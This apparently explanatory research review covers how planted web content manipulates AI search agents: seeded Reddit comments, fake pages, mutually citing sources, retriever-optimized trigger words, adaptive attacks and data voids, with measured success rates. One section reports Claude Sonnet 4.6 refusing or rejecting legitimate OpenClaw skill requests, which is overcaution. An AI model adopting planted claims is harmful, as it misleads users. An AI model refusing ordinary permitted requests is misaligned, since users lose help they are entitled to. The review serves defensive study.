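Reddit and YouTube were absent from Claude's results, where programming sites such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Microsoft's documentation ranked highest. The search engine must be part of the reason, because the results also differed when the researchers gave each company's model the same prompts, though Claude's users may also ask more about code. Since Reddit was absent, a comment on r/austinfood would not reach Claude, but an attacker could still plant content on GitHub or Stack Overflow, where anyone can post. DeepSeek's results favored Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network that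 also has public posts.

These preferences can change within days. Tousseyn (2026) reports in *Reddit GEO in 2026* that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in the United States fell from 4.01% to 0.44% in August 2026, in two steps less than a week apart. The data come from Otterly.AI, a company whose business is making brands more visible in AI answers, but the drop fits what Promptwatch noticed that month. The ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues studied go back to 2023, so Reddit's prominence in them may already be out of date.

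### Planted posts on real forums

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the forum to influence AI search engines (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Members can still discuss these subjects in weekly group threads (Jacobs, *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*).

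The posts are harder to spot than ordinary spam. Jacobs quotes a moderator who says companies start with a vague, provocative question, such as whether the hype about vitamin D is justified. Once people are arguing, someone mentions a product by name. The accounts often have long, normal-looking histories, and some belong to real people who are paid to post.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* also includes an example from a moderator. Someone asked for advice about their cholesterol and attached screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After getting replies, they added a link to the app to the post "since people keep asking". The moderator believes the app's creators wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

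Zhang and colleagues write that a supplement forum recognised the attacks and changed its rules after publicity about their study. There is little other evidence that the publicity led to the change. In the part of the announcement that Koebler quotes, the moderators blame companies and a surge of interest in peptides, and don't mention any research. 404 Media published its own article about the study on 15 June, after the ban. The moderators' account is good evidence that companies are trying to manipulate agents, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

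The new rule stops people from opening new threads, but the Cornell attack adds a comment to an old thread that search engines already rank highly. Attackers can still use old threads unless moderators watch those too.

Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate how long a planted comment would survive on Reddit. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) credits Reddit's AI tools with eliminating nearly two million fake votes a day and reducing users' exposure to spam by 20%. But a fake sentence praising a restaurant is harder to identify than a fake vote because, as Zhang told 404 Media, real customers write such sentences too.

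For an experiment, Otterly.AI created four Reddit communities, posted on the same 60 topics in each, and used bots to add comments and upvotes in some of them. Tousseyn says that within 60 days the communities ranked sixth for AI citations among 126 established ones. The number of citations is unclear, since the article gives both 474 and 3,740. Around 22 June, Reddit banned all four communities for content manipulation.

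After the ban, the citations declined gradually and ended around 8 August, when ChatGPT's use of Reddit collapsed anyway. If these figures are right, agents kept citing deleted pages for almost seven weeks. A planted comment could likewise be cited for a while after its removal, though this is one company's experience with pages it had artificially promoted.

### Publishing a new page instead

An attacker who can't or doesn't want to edit an existing page can publish a new one. The attacker then controls the whole page, including its title, and no moderator can delete it. But the page starts with no readers, links or search ranking.

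Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* measured the effect of adding a new document in a controlled setting. The researchers used 641 difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test in which the agent must identify something from a chain of clues. For each question, they had a model write a document supporting a particular wrong answer. They added these to a collection of more than 100,000 clean documents and had agents search it, using OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

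When the researchers inserted the false document directly into the search results, about 80% of answers matched the wrong answer it supported. When the agent had to find the document itself, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%.

These two results allow a rough estimate of how often the planted documents reached agents. If agents accepted the documents as readily when they found them on their own, the rate would be about 22.9% ÷ 80%, or only 29%, even though each document was written to fit one question exactly and the collection was far smaller than the web. However, the questions were convoluted, so the agents' queries must often have started far from the planted document's subject. A page about a simple question should be easier to find.

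Salesforce also tested what it calls generic documents. A model extracted three facts from each question and wrote a false document around each one. The success rate was 18.5%, nearly as high as with one document per question. This is encouraging for attackers, but the test used three documents per question, and the model still had the question and the desired wrong answer when it wrote them. An attacker who knew only the general topic would have less information to work with.

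In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether an agent's search would return a planted document. They added one document at a time to 11 standard test collections, which ranged from about 26,000 documents to 8.8 million, and checked whether it reached the top five results for a given query.

The document never appeared without special preparation. That is not very surprising, because its text, a hidden instruction to ignore other information and answer "Yes", had nothing to do with the queries. A fake restaurant review would be more relevant to a search for restaurants.

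The researchers then used software to find a few words to put in front of the text so that the search system would rate it as relevant. The software tried many word combinations and kept those that brought the document's meaning, as the system calculated it, closest to the query's. With about ten such words, the document reached the top five nearly every time in most of the collections.

The attack's success depended on how many good answers the collection already contained, which fits the idea of a data void. The collection's size made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured this competition by the score of the fifth-best honest document, which a planted document has to beat. In a medical collection where that score averaged 0.64, the attack never failed. In a collection of general web passages, the score averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for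 those where it failed.

Paraphrasing the query also did little to keep the document out of the results. In most of the collections, it reduced the share of queries that returned the document by less than 10%. That reduction disappeared when the researchers prepared the document for several paraphrases at once.

A similar pattern appeared with agents searching a collection of emails. The agents rewrote users' questions, sometimes heavily. In one task, a planted email that began with the user's exact question reached GPT-4o's top five results only 56% of the time, while one specially prepared to match the question's meaning always did.

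### From closed collections to the open web

Both Salesforce and Chang and colleagues used closed collections, which are much easier to get a page into than Google's results. The researchers added their documents directly, and the documents were searchable at once. A search engine has to find a new web page first, and might not index it.

Ranking is also simpler in a closed collection. Salesforce's search tool compared the words in the query with those in each document, and Chang and colleagues' systems compared meanings. Neither used links from other sites or the publisher's history of spam to rank documents. Web search engines use such signals, which an attacker can't create just by changing the text. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test systems that combine several search methods or re-rank the results.

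Chang and colleagues' attacker could also measure progress by scoring up to 150,000 candidate texts for each query with the same model that the search system used. An attacker targeting Google couldn't do this, because Google doesn't let outsiders score texts against its ranking. Even among the models in the study, a document prepared for one company's model often failed with another's.

Competition on the web is harder to judge. For a popular query, thousands of honest companies and their marketing consultants are also trying to reach the first page. But a search engine's index has no good answer for many other queries, and someone who finds one of these may face less competition than in a test collection, whose designers usually made sure that each question had a good answer.

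The closed-collection results apply more directly to agents that search a company's internal documents or email, because an outsider can sometimes add text to those collections by sending a message. For agents that search the web, the results mainly indicate what could happen once the obstacles that the experiments left out no longer block a page.

Adding to an established page avoids most of those obstacles, since the search engine has already found and ranked it. But the attacker has to get past moderators, fit the claim into a few sentences and hope that the agent reads that far. The better choice probably depends on how much people have already written about the topic. An attacker interested in Xfinity cancellations can choose from dozens of threads that agents repeatedly retrieve, and a new page would have to compete with all of them. Thomas Germain's hot-dog contest had no existing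 thread to add to, and a page on a personal website was enough.

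## Whether agents accept what a planted page says

The Cornell tests used only one small language model, so they don't show how much adoption varies between models. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, by Chen and colleagues, gave 13 models the same planted pages and found very large differences in adoption.

### The same pages, 13 models

The study has 44 questions that ask for a recommendation, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each one, the researchers invented something to promote, such as GlucoBalance Pro, a supplement for people with type 2 diabetes, and had GPT-5.4-mini write fake pages about it. Each model answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and once with each of six kinds of planted content. This gave 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks.

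The planted content always reached the agent, so the success rates measure only how often agents accepted it. An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". With ordinary search results, no model recommended an invented product.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the planted product in none of its 264 attack cases, GPT-5.4-mini in two (0.8%), and Gemini 3 Flash in 83 (31.4%), the highest rate. The average was 13.4%. Cheaper models recommended the planted product more often than more expensive ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did so in 12.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues worry that people on cheaper plans get less protection without knowing it.

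The success rate also varied by topic. Averaged over all models and kinds of attack, it was about 22% for consumer technology, 19% for law, 7% for health and 5% for finance.

Planted pages can affect answers even when the rate is zero. The researchers also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's claim, compared with the same model's answer to the same question without an attack. In eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cases, the answer moved substantially without recommending the product.

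The models that best resisted planted pages seem to have done so for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question and probably relied more on its training.

### Commands, authority and agreement

The table shows the average success rate across the 13 models for each kind of planted content.

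| Planted content | What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Text invisible to human visitors that tells the agent to favor the product | 0.3% |
| Misleading snippet | A snippet that praises the product, above a neutral page that doesn't mention it | 1.2% |
| Hidden claim | Invisible text that presents a false finding about the product as fact | 2.4% |
| One false authority | A page that looks like the work of an institution or expert | 14.2% |
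| Apparently independent sources | Three pages of different types, such as a report, a news article and a forum thread, that agree without mentioning one another | 24.8% |
| Sources that cite one another | A false authority, a review that cites it, and a forum thread that cites both | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, even on the weaker models. False evidence was much more effective. On Gemini 3 Flash, the same invisible text succeeded 2.3% of the time when phrased as an order and 18.2% when phrased as a claim.

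Three pages that cite one another contain no more evidence than the first page alone, because the others only repeat it. Yet they were more convincing to most models than three pages that made the same claim independently. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, at 66% for the citing pages and 73% for the independent ones.

The averages don't show how much of this came from the number of planted pages, because the first four kinds of attack replaced one of the ten search results and the last two replaced three.

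### How many sources it takes

Chen and colleagues therefore varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one apparently independent source, 55% with two and 77% with three. When they repeated one authoritative page instead, the rate stayed roughly flat.

A sensible reader would treat honest sources the same way, because three strangers who recommend the same lawyer are better evidence than one stranger who recommends that lawyer three times. The agent goes wrong by treating three different-looking pages as the work of three different authors.

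Rank made no clear difference. Three independent-looking pages succeeded 77% of the time at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With only about 44 questions for each position, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and a larger real difference could have gone undetected. But *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly identical rates for all positions, between 64.5% and 66.2%.

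The two studies differ on whether the number of sources matters. Zhu and colleagues gave agents documents supporting a false conclusion on 100 research tasks, and found that adding more documents made little difference. Across six combinations of agent software and language model, 54.7% of reports reached the false conclusion with one document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

One possible explanation is that the effect is specific to Google's models. Chen and colleagues used only a Gemini model in their test, and when Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, the rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three. Another possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues' documents were all made to look like papers from prestigious institutions, so a second one added less variety than a forum thread adds to a news article.

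If agreement between pages does help, it helps most when the attacker can predict an agent's searches well. Suppose an attacker publishes three pages, and each independently has a 20% chance of reaching the agent. At Gemini 3 Flash's adoption rates, the attack succeeds in 21% of runs, compared with 8% for a single page. Nearly all of that gain comes from having three chances to reach the agent, because the agent would rarely see two of the pages together. If each page has an 80% chance, success rises from 31% with one page to 64% with three, and most of the gain comes from the pages agreeing.

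Someone who can predict both an agent's first query and its follow-ups could plant a different page for each, so that every check would seem to confirm the claim. However, Chen and colleagues put the agreeing pages in the same list of results, so nobody has tested whether such pages are as persuasive when they are spread over several searches.

Agents may also be more likely to accept a planted page that answers a late query. When Zhu and colleagues introduced the false documents at the start of the research, 40.5% of reports adopted the documents' conclusion. When they introduced them just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5% did. Later searches apparently gave the agent a chance to find something better. But late queries are harder for an attacker to guess, because they depend on everything the agent has read so far.

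### One bad page among good ones

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test, covered more kinds of harm. It tested 17 models on 300 cases about false information, hidden instructions, advertising, bias and harmful advice. The test added one unreliable page to the real results of the agent's first search. Any later searches returned only real results.

The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a set-up that searched once for the user's exact words. The same model's rate was 77.8% when it could choose its own searches and 57.4% when it worked as a deep research agent. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches. As in Chen and colleagues' study, false information succeeded more often than instructions. When choosing its own searches, GPT-5 never followed a hidden instruction but still accepted other planted content.

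These rates are probably higher than they would be for a random set of questions. The researchers kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already believed the false page. They also designed these pages to describe events after the models' training, so the models couldn't reject them from memory.

Requiring more searches made the unreliable page less successful. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to search three times, the page succeeded in 50% of cases, and with nine forced searches it succeeded in 37%. When they allowed that many searches but didn't require them, the rate stayed around 74% because the model tended to stop early.

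The software around a model can also make the model easier to persuade. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a single false authority persuaded Gemini 3 Flash 27% of the time in a basic set-up and 59% of the time inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Two other models were harder to persuade inside OpenClaw. A published rate therefore applies to a model and its software together, and may not hold for another product that uses the same model.

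Models can often recognise a falsehood when asked to check it. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged false. The research agents were built on three of those models, yet they adopted the false conclusions in more than half of their reports. Agents in the middle of a long task apparently don't check claims that they could check.

### Rejecting the real thing

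An agent can avoid every planted product by distrusting everything unfamiliar, but it then fails users who ask about real products it doesn't recognize. Chen and colleagues found this in a separate, small experiment on OpenClaw, an assistant that users extend with add-ons called skills. A bad recommendation can lead these users to install harmful software. The researchers asked ten questions about skills for high-stakes jobs such as payroll and trading.

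With ordinary search results and no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered none of the ten usefully. In eight cases, it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of an OpenClaw skill, although both are legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly.

The researchers then planted three pages recommending an invented skill. Claude refused all ten times. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install the fake skill all ten times, and the newer GPT-5.5 also accepted it all ten times. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini had recommended a planted product in only 0.8% of cases, perhaps because it already had information about established password managers and index funds. It had no such information about skills.

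Claude's refusals don't seem to reflect a general distrust of new software, though all the samples are tiny. It wrongly rejected none of the eight ordinary developer tools in a further check, and none of three cases involving a rival assistant called Hermes. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill would only read information, for instance reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer to three of them.

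Excessive suspicion can also help an attacker. Someone who wants to hurt a competitor could fill a product category with obvious fakes, which might be enough to make a wary agent warn users away from the genuine products too.

### Attacks that adapt

Most experiments use planted pages that stay the same whatever the agent does. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such fixed attacks with ones that change after each round based on what worked. They tested five models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on 100 questions from each of three standard sets.

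The researchers counted two kinds of successful attack. In one, the agent used the forged page as evidence. In the other, it noticed that the page conflicted with real ones, couldn't resolve the conflict and gave no answer. The table shows results averaged over all models and question sets, before and after the researchers told the agents about the attacks in use.

| Attack | Used forged page, before | No answer, before | Used forged page, after | No answer, after |
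|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fixed attack | 51% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| Adaptive attack, third round | 16% | 49% | 17% | 48% |

Wang and colleagues add the two kinds of success together. On that combined measure, the adaptive attack leads by 65% to 56% before the warning and by 65% to 38% after it. Its main advantage is that the warning barely affected it.

But an attacker who wants agents to repeat a false claim would have done better with the fixed attack, even after the warning. The adaptive attack mostly stopped agents from answering. This may be because the researchers rewarded it equally for preventing an answer and for getting its claim accepted. An attack that adapted only to get its claim accepted might have a higher adoption rate, but they didn't test one.

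### Newer models

Companies have already replaced many of the models in these studies, and the results for newer ones are mixed. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 with 540 invented claims. The three models accepted less than 3% of the claims when asked directly, without searching.

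The researchers then put six agents in a group with a small simulated web. One agent promoted a claim in messages and in articles that the others could find by searching. After ten rounds, the other agents accepted the claim 35% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 40% with Claude Opus 5 and 50% with GPT-5.5.

Sonnet 4.6's 0% and Sonnet 5's 35% do not show that Claude got worse, because Yu and colleagues' agents also heard from one another and remembered earlier rounds, and the simulated web began with no information about the invented subject. Still, the results make it hard to argue that newer models have solved the problem.

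Models still differ widely. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 shopping trips in total and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them, but Claude Opus never did.

Some evidence also comes from real scam sites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

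The true adoption rate is probably lower than 57%. The testers saw only the chatbots' answers, so they could not count cases where a chatbot found a scam site but didn't mention it.

### When nothing contradicts the page

Agents would presumably accept a planted page's claims more often in a data void. An agent choosing a password manager can ignore an unknown brand and recommend a well-known one. But if a user asks what an invented term means, the planted page may contain the only answer, so the agent must either repeat it or admit that it found nothing reliable.

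Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested on the live web whether AI systems accept what planted pages say. They chose 56 subjects with little or no reliable coverage, such as the made-up term "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and published one harmless false page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these subjects in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and only 27% of the answers that used its content included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

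The 31% depends on both whether the search returned the planted page and whether the agent accepted its claims. For the 41 pages that the researchers had put on an established website or submitted to Google, the figure was 42%. Since 42% of 41 pages is about 31% of 56, the other 15 pages must have almost never appeared. So many of the failures probably happened because the search didn't return the page, and agents that did receive it may have accepted its claims well over 42% of the time.

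*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a similar test with ten invented topics on ten AI search platforms. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail from one. These figures are close, so answers that cited a post probably tended to repeat it too. Results seem to have varied a lot between platforms and topics. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes what is apparently the same research and reports that four English-language tools cited one made-up concept within a week, but that other topics mostly failed.

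Neither study has a proper comparison with well-covered topics. Guerra and colleagues attached one absurd claim to a heavily reported story, the Epstein files, and it appeared in only 11% of answers, but that result comes from a single page. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots also did better on widely reported propaganda, debunking about three quarters of the false stories. Those stories differ from invented terms in many ways besides coverage, as do the questions in the chatbot audits of the Pravda network.

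In the closest thing to a direct test, Yu and colleagues waited until agents believed the invented claims, then added articles refuting them to the simulated web. Acceptance fell from 84% to 57%, so more than half of the agents' final judgements still accepted the claims. Because these agents remembered earlier rounds, a new agent that found both sides at once might be harder to fool. Measuring the effect of a void properly would require showing the same planted page to the same model several times and changing only the number of pages that contradict it.

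## Whether agents are easier to target than human researchers

The argument that agents are easier targets than people has four premises:

1. Agents that receive the same question send more similar queries than people do.
2. When queries are more similar, one planted page can reach more searches.
3. Attackers can rehearse against the same agent that everyone else uses.
4. Agents judge sources no better than people do.

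If all of these premises are true, misleading an agent's users should take less effort per victim than misleading people who search for themselves. This could hold even if one premise is false. For example, if attackers can rehearse and agents believe what they read, agents may be easier targets even if they never word a search the same way twice.

The answer also depends on which people agents are compared with. A reporter who spends a week on a story is presumably harder to fool than someone who glances at the first result. Most of the evidence about how people search comes from crowd workers and survey panels, so it applies better to ordinary searchers than to professionals.

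### Whether agents' queries are more alike

Perplexity's queries barely change when someone repeats a prompt, but two ChatGPT runs produce matching queries about as rarely as two people do. For an attacker, the similarity of the queries matters less than whether agents get more similar search results than people do.

In *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. They had it write queries for 99 of the situations in UQV100, a collection of crowd workers' queries. They then ran both sets of queries through the same search system and compared the top ten documents.

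The workers' queries turned up about 191 different documents per topic, and the model's only 94 to 105. This gap supports the premise less strongly than it appears to, because the model also wrote only about half as many different queries. Comparing the queries in pairs largely avoids this problem. The researchers scored the overlap between two queries' results from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of each list. Two human queries on the same topic scored 0.20 on average, and two of the model's scored between 0.22 and 0.24, so the model's queries led to only slightly more similar pages.

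An agent's searches might be more uniform than the GPT-3.5 queries, because the researchers had asked for a varied set. They might also be less uniform, because real users word their questions differently and have different conversation histories.

Personal context could make agents' queries more varied than people's, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does. People's circumstances also affect what they type, but someone who types three words into Google leaves most of those circumstances out. An agent that can draw on a year of conversations may include some of them.

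Agents' later queries also depend on what the earlier ones returned, so slightly different initial results can lead two runs to different searches. However, a planted page that appears early in both runs may influence their later queries in the same way.

For now, the premise looks doubtful for ChatGPT. It is more plausible for Perplexity, at least when users phrase their questions alike.

### Whether similar queries help an attacker

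People who want the same information often see different pages because they word their searches differently. For *Where Do Queries Come From?* (2022), Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues sent Google all 5,744 different UQV100 queries in early 2022 and compared the first page of results for each pair of queries on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.33 on the same kind of scale, and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.66 depending on the topic. When they sent Google the same query ten times within five minutes, the average was 0.97.

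An agent that turned every user's version of a question into the same query would remove most of this variety in wording. An attacker whose page ranked well for that query could reach nearly all of the agent's users who asked the question, but might reach only some of the people who searched for themselves. This is good evidence that uniform wording would help an attacker.

But an attacker doesn't necessarily need searches to be worded the same way. Two lists of ten results may share only three pages, yet one of those three may appear in every other list too. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the same Reddit threads kept turning up.

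Uniformity also doesn't extend across products, because their search engines favor different websites, as Amani and colleagues found. People are arguably more uniform in this respect, since most use Google.

People also focus on the first few search results, so a planted page that ranked first for a popular query would mislead many of them, even if they think independently. But first place is hard to reach, and an attacker who targets agents often doesn't need it.

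### More searches and more results

An agent that searches more often than a person has more chances to come across a planted page, even if its queries are no easier to predict. Suppose that each query has a chance *c* of returning the page, and that the agent sends *m* queries whose results are independent. The chance that every query misses the page is (1 − c) multiplied by itself *m* times, so:

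exposure = 1 − (1 − c)^m

The table compares someone who searches twice with an agent that searches five times. The last column shows an agent whose five queries all return the same list, so the extra searches make no difference.

| Chance per query | Two independent queries | Five independent queries | Five queries with the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 67.2% | 20% |

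Search volume and predictability separately increase exposure to planted pages. If each query has a 5% chance of exposure, going from two independent searches to five raises the overall chance from 9.8% to 22.6%. Predictability raises the chance per query, because an attacker who knows roughly what the agent will search for can prepare a page to match. If it raises that chance from 5% to 20%, the overall chance with two searches goes from 9.8% to 36%. With five searches at 20% each, it reaches 67.2%.

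Similar queries can therefore help or hinder an attacker. If different users' agents send similar queries, a page that matches one user's search will match the others' too. But if one agent sends five similar queries for the same question, it keeps getting the same results and has fewer chances to find the planted page. If each query has a 20% chance of returning that page, an agent that repeats the same query is less likely to find it than a person who searches twice in different ways.

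Real agents fall between the last two columns. Pezzuti and colleagues found that queries their small agents generated from the same question had an average word overlap of 35% for one set of questions and 83% for another. Similarly worded queries don't always return the same results, as the Google experiment showed, but queries with an overlap of 83% are unlikely to act like independent ones.

Agents don't always search more than people. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, Claude averaged 1.8 queries per prompt when it searched, compared with 3.1 for ChatGPT and 4.6 for Grok. Pezzuti and colleagues cite research in which dissatisfied people typically gave up after rewording a query two or three times. One of their agents searched 186 times for a single question, but it averaged about one search for every two questions because it usually answered without searching.

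The number of results an agent receives probably matters more. For each prompt that led to a search, ChatGPT received an average of 43 results and Claude about 17, while a person might open two or three.

Suppose a planted page has a 20% chance of appearing among the ten results for any query, and is equally likely to be in any position. A person who looks only at the top two results has a 4% chance of seeing it in one search and a 7.8% chance in two independent searches. An agent that receives all ten results and sends five independent queries has a 67.2% chance. The agent is more than eight times as likely to see the page as the person who searches twice, even though the attacker can predict its queries no better than the person's.

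This example exaggerates the gap somewhat. False snippets can also mislead people who read them without clicking. A planted page also appears alongside all the legitimate pages the agent collects, which may make the agent less likely to believe it. But the agent receives 43 pages while the person opens two, a difference large enough that volume alone could make the agent more exposed.

### Rehearsing an attack

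An attacker can ask ChatGPT a likely question fifty times, each time testing nearly the same system that will answer other people. This is the best-supported of the four premises, but attackers can also test in advance what human searchers are likely to see, by typing a query into Google. They could also pay crowd workers to learn how people word their searches, as UQV100 did.

Tests on people are slower and more expensive than tests on agents. They are also less informative, because one crowd worker's searches are weak evidence of how someone else will search. An attacker testing whether a page is convincing needs new people for every draft, because reading one draft can affect how a person judges the next. An agent without saved memories can be reused because it doesn't remember earlier drafts.

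In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) ran agents through 70,440 tests, some with false articles and some without, but compared them with only a small sample of people, presumably partly because people cost more to test. An attacker would face the same difference in cost, though on a much smaller scale.

An attacker's test runs may not predict what the agent will search for during the attack, because the tests lack the victim's conversation history and the company may change the agent in the meantime. People's search habits probably change more slowly, so a good guess about them should stay useful for longer.

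Showing a draft to an agent in private also doesn't reveal where Google would rank the page. This obstacle is much the same whether the page targets people or agents.

### When many users share one model

If millions of people rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Researchers call this shared reliance an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

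People can share errors without making more of them on average. Suppose a false claim has a 10% chance of fooling each of 1,000 people. If they judge it independently, it will fool about 100 of them, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If they all rely on an agent that gives everyone the same answer, and the claim has a 10% chance of fooling the agent, it will fool either nobody or all 1,000, which is still an average of 100.

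An attacker who can rehearse on the agent can publish only the claims that work. An attacker who tries 20 such claims can expect about two to work, and each of those will fool all 1,000 users who see it. With independent people, every claim in this example fools about 100, so testing can't find a better one. Rehearsal and shared errors are therefore more dangerous together than either would be alone.

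Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. If two friends are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong about the same question 1% of the time. If they both ask the same perfectly consistent agent, and it is wrong 10% of the time, they will both be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement may make them more confident.

Real agents respond inconsistently to planted text. Zhang and colleagues saw it succeed in some runs and fail in others, and Chen and colleagues found large differences between models. Agents are better thought of as a few large groups, divided by model, with some variation within each group.

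People share errors too, as when Newsweek's headline about the Sutherland Springs shooting appeared in everyone's search results. But some readers will doubt a headline because they know the subject or distrust the publisher. Users of the same agent can also question what it tells them, but they may have less information to judge it by if they see only a finished answer.

### What happens when people search to check a claim

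People are not especially good at checking sources, so agents don't have to be very good to match them. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in the United States that tested whether searching online helps people recognise false news.

Participants read popular recent articles and rated each one as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct answer. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

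| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Increase in false articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People whom they encouraged to search and people whom they didn't, within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | New people before and after searching, with the articles from experiment 2, three to six months later | 6.6 points |
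| 4 | People before and after searching, with articles about COVID-19 in June 2020 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | People who had to search Google and people who didn't, within 72 hours | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment, the relative increase was 19%, which implies that about 30% of ratings were wrong without encouragement to search and 36% with it. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false.

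The effect was nearly as large months later, when fact-checkers had had time to respond. It also appeared for COVID-19, which reputable outlets were covering constantly.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the fifth experiment, in which a browser extension recorded the search results. They used NewsGuard's ratings to judge the news sites that Google returned. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching was associated with more belief in false articles among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites, but it made no detectable difference among people who saw only very reliable sites.

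This suggests, but doesn't prove, that bad results cause the harm. The researchers didn't assign the results at random, and the people who got bad ones may have been easier to convince for other reasons. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. Part of the effect may be that people become more confident in a story when they find other pages that repeat it.

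*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. In that study, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched the internet. Their average credibility rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 before the search to 1.9 after it, perhaps partly because they already doubted the videos. The videos may also have repeated older claims that were easier to debunk than a two-day-old article. Searching doesn't always make people more gullible, and the quality of what they find seems to matter a lot.

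### Specific phrases and data voids

In the fifth experiment, the wording of people's queries made a large difference to what they found. About 9% of the queries were the exact headline or web address of the article. Of those about false articles, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The article itself accounts for some of the gap, but when Aslett and colleagues excluded it, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

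One of the false articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reputable publishers had written about famine but had no reason to use the longer phrase, so people who copied it from the article were more likely to land in a data void.

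Publishers of false news can therefore lead people searching independently to use similar queries by giving them a phrase to look up. In this respect, human queries are less varied than the argument about agents assumes. People with lower digital literacy, who most needed good results, were more likely to search for a headline or web address and so more likely to get bad results.

Agents usually write longer queries than people do, and their queries become more specific as the research goes on. Specific queries are harder to guess, but an attacker's page has fewer legitimate pages to outrank. Suppose an agent sends a general query in 40% of its runs, and the attacker's page has a 1% chance of appearing in the results. The page then appears in 0.4% of runs. If the agent sends a specific query in only 2% of its runs, but the page has a 50% chance of appearing, it appears in 1% of runs. In this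 hypothetical example, the specific query is the better target even though the agent sends it one-twentieth as often.

Whether a specific query leads to a void, however, depends on who else uses its words. The long, technical query about mad cow disease that Ma and colleagues got from a model should lead to pages from hospitals and health agencies, since they use similar language.

The danger is greater when the agent's search terms come from a bad source. If a user asks about "engineered famine", the agent may keep the phrase in its query because it looks like a name. An attacker who supplied the phrase then doesn't have to guess the query.

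### People and agents with the same planted page

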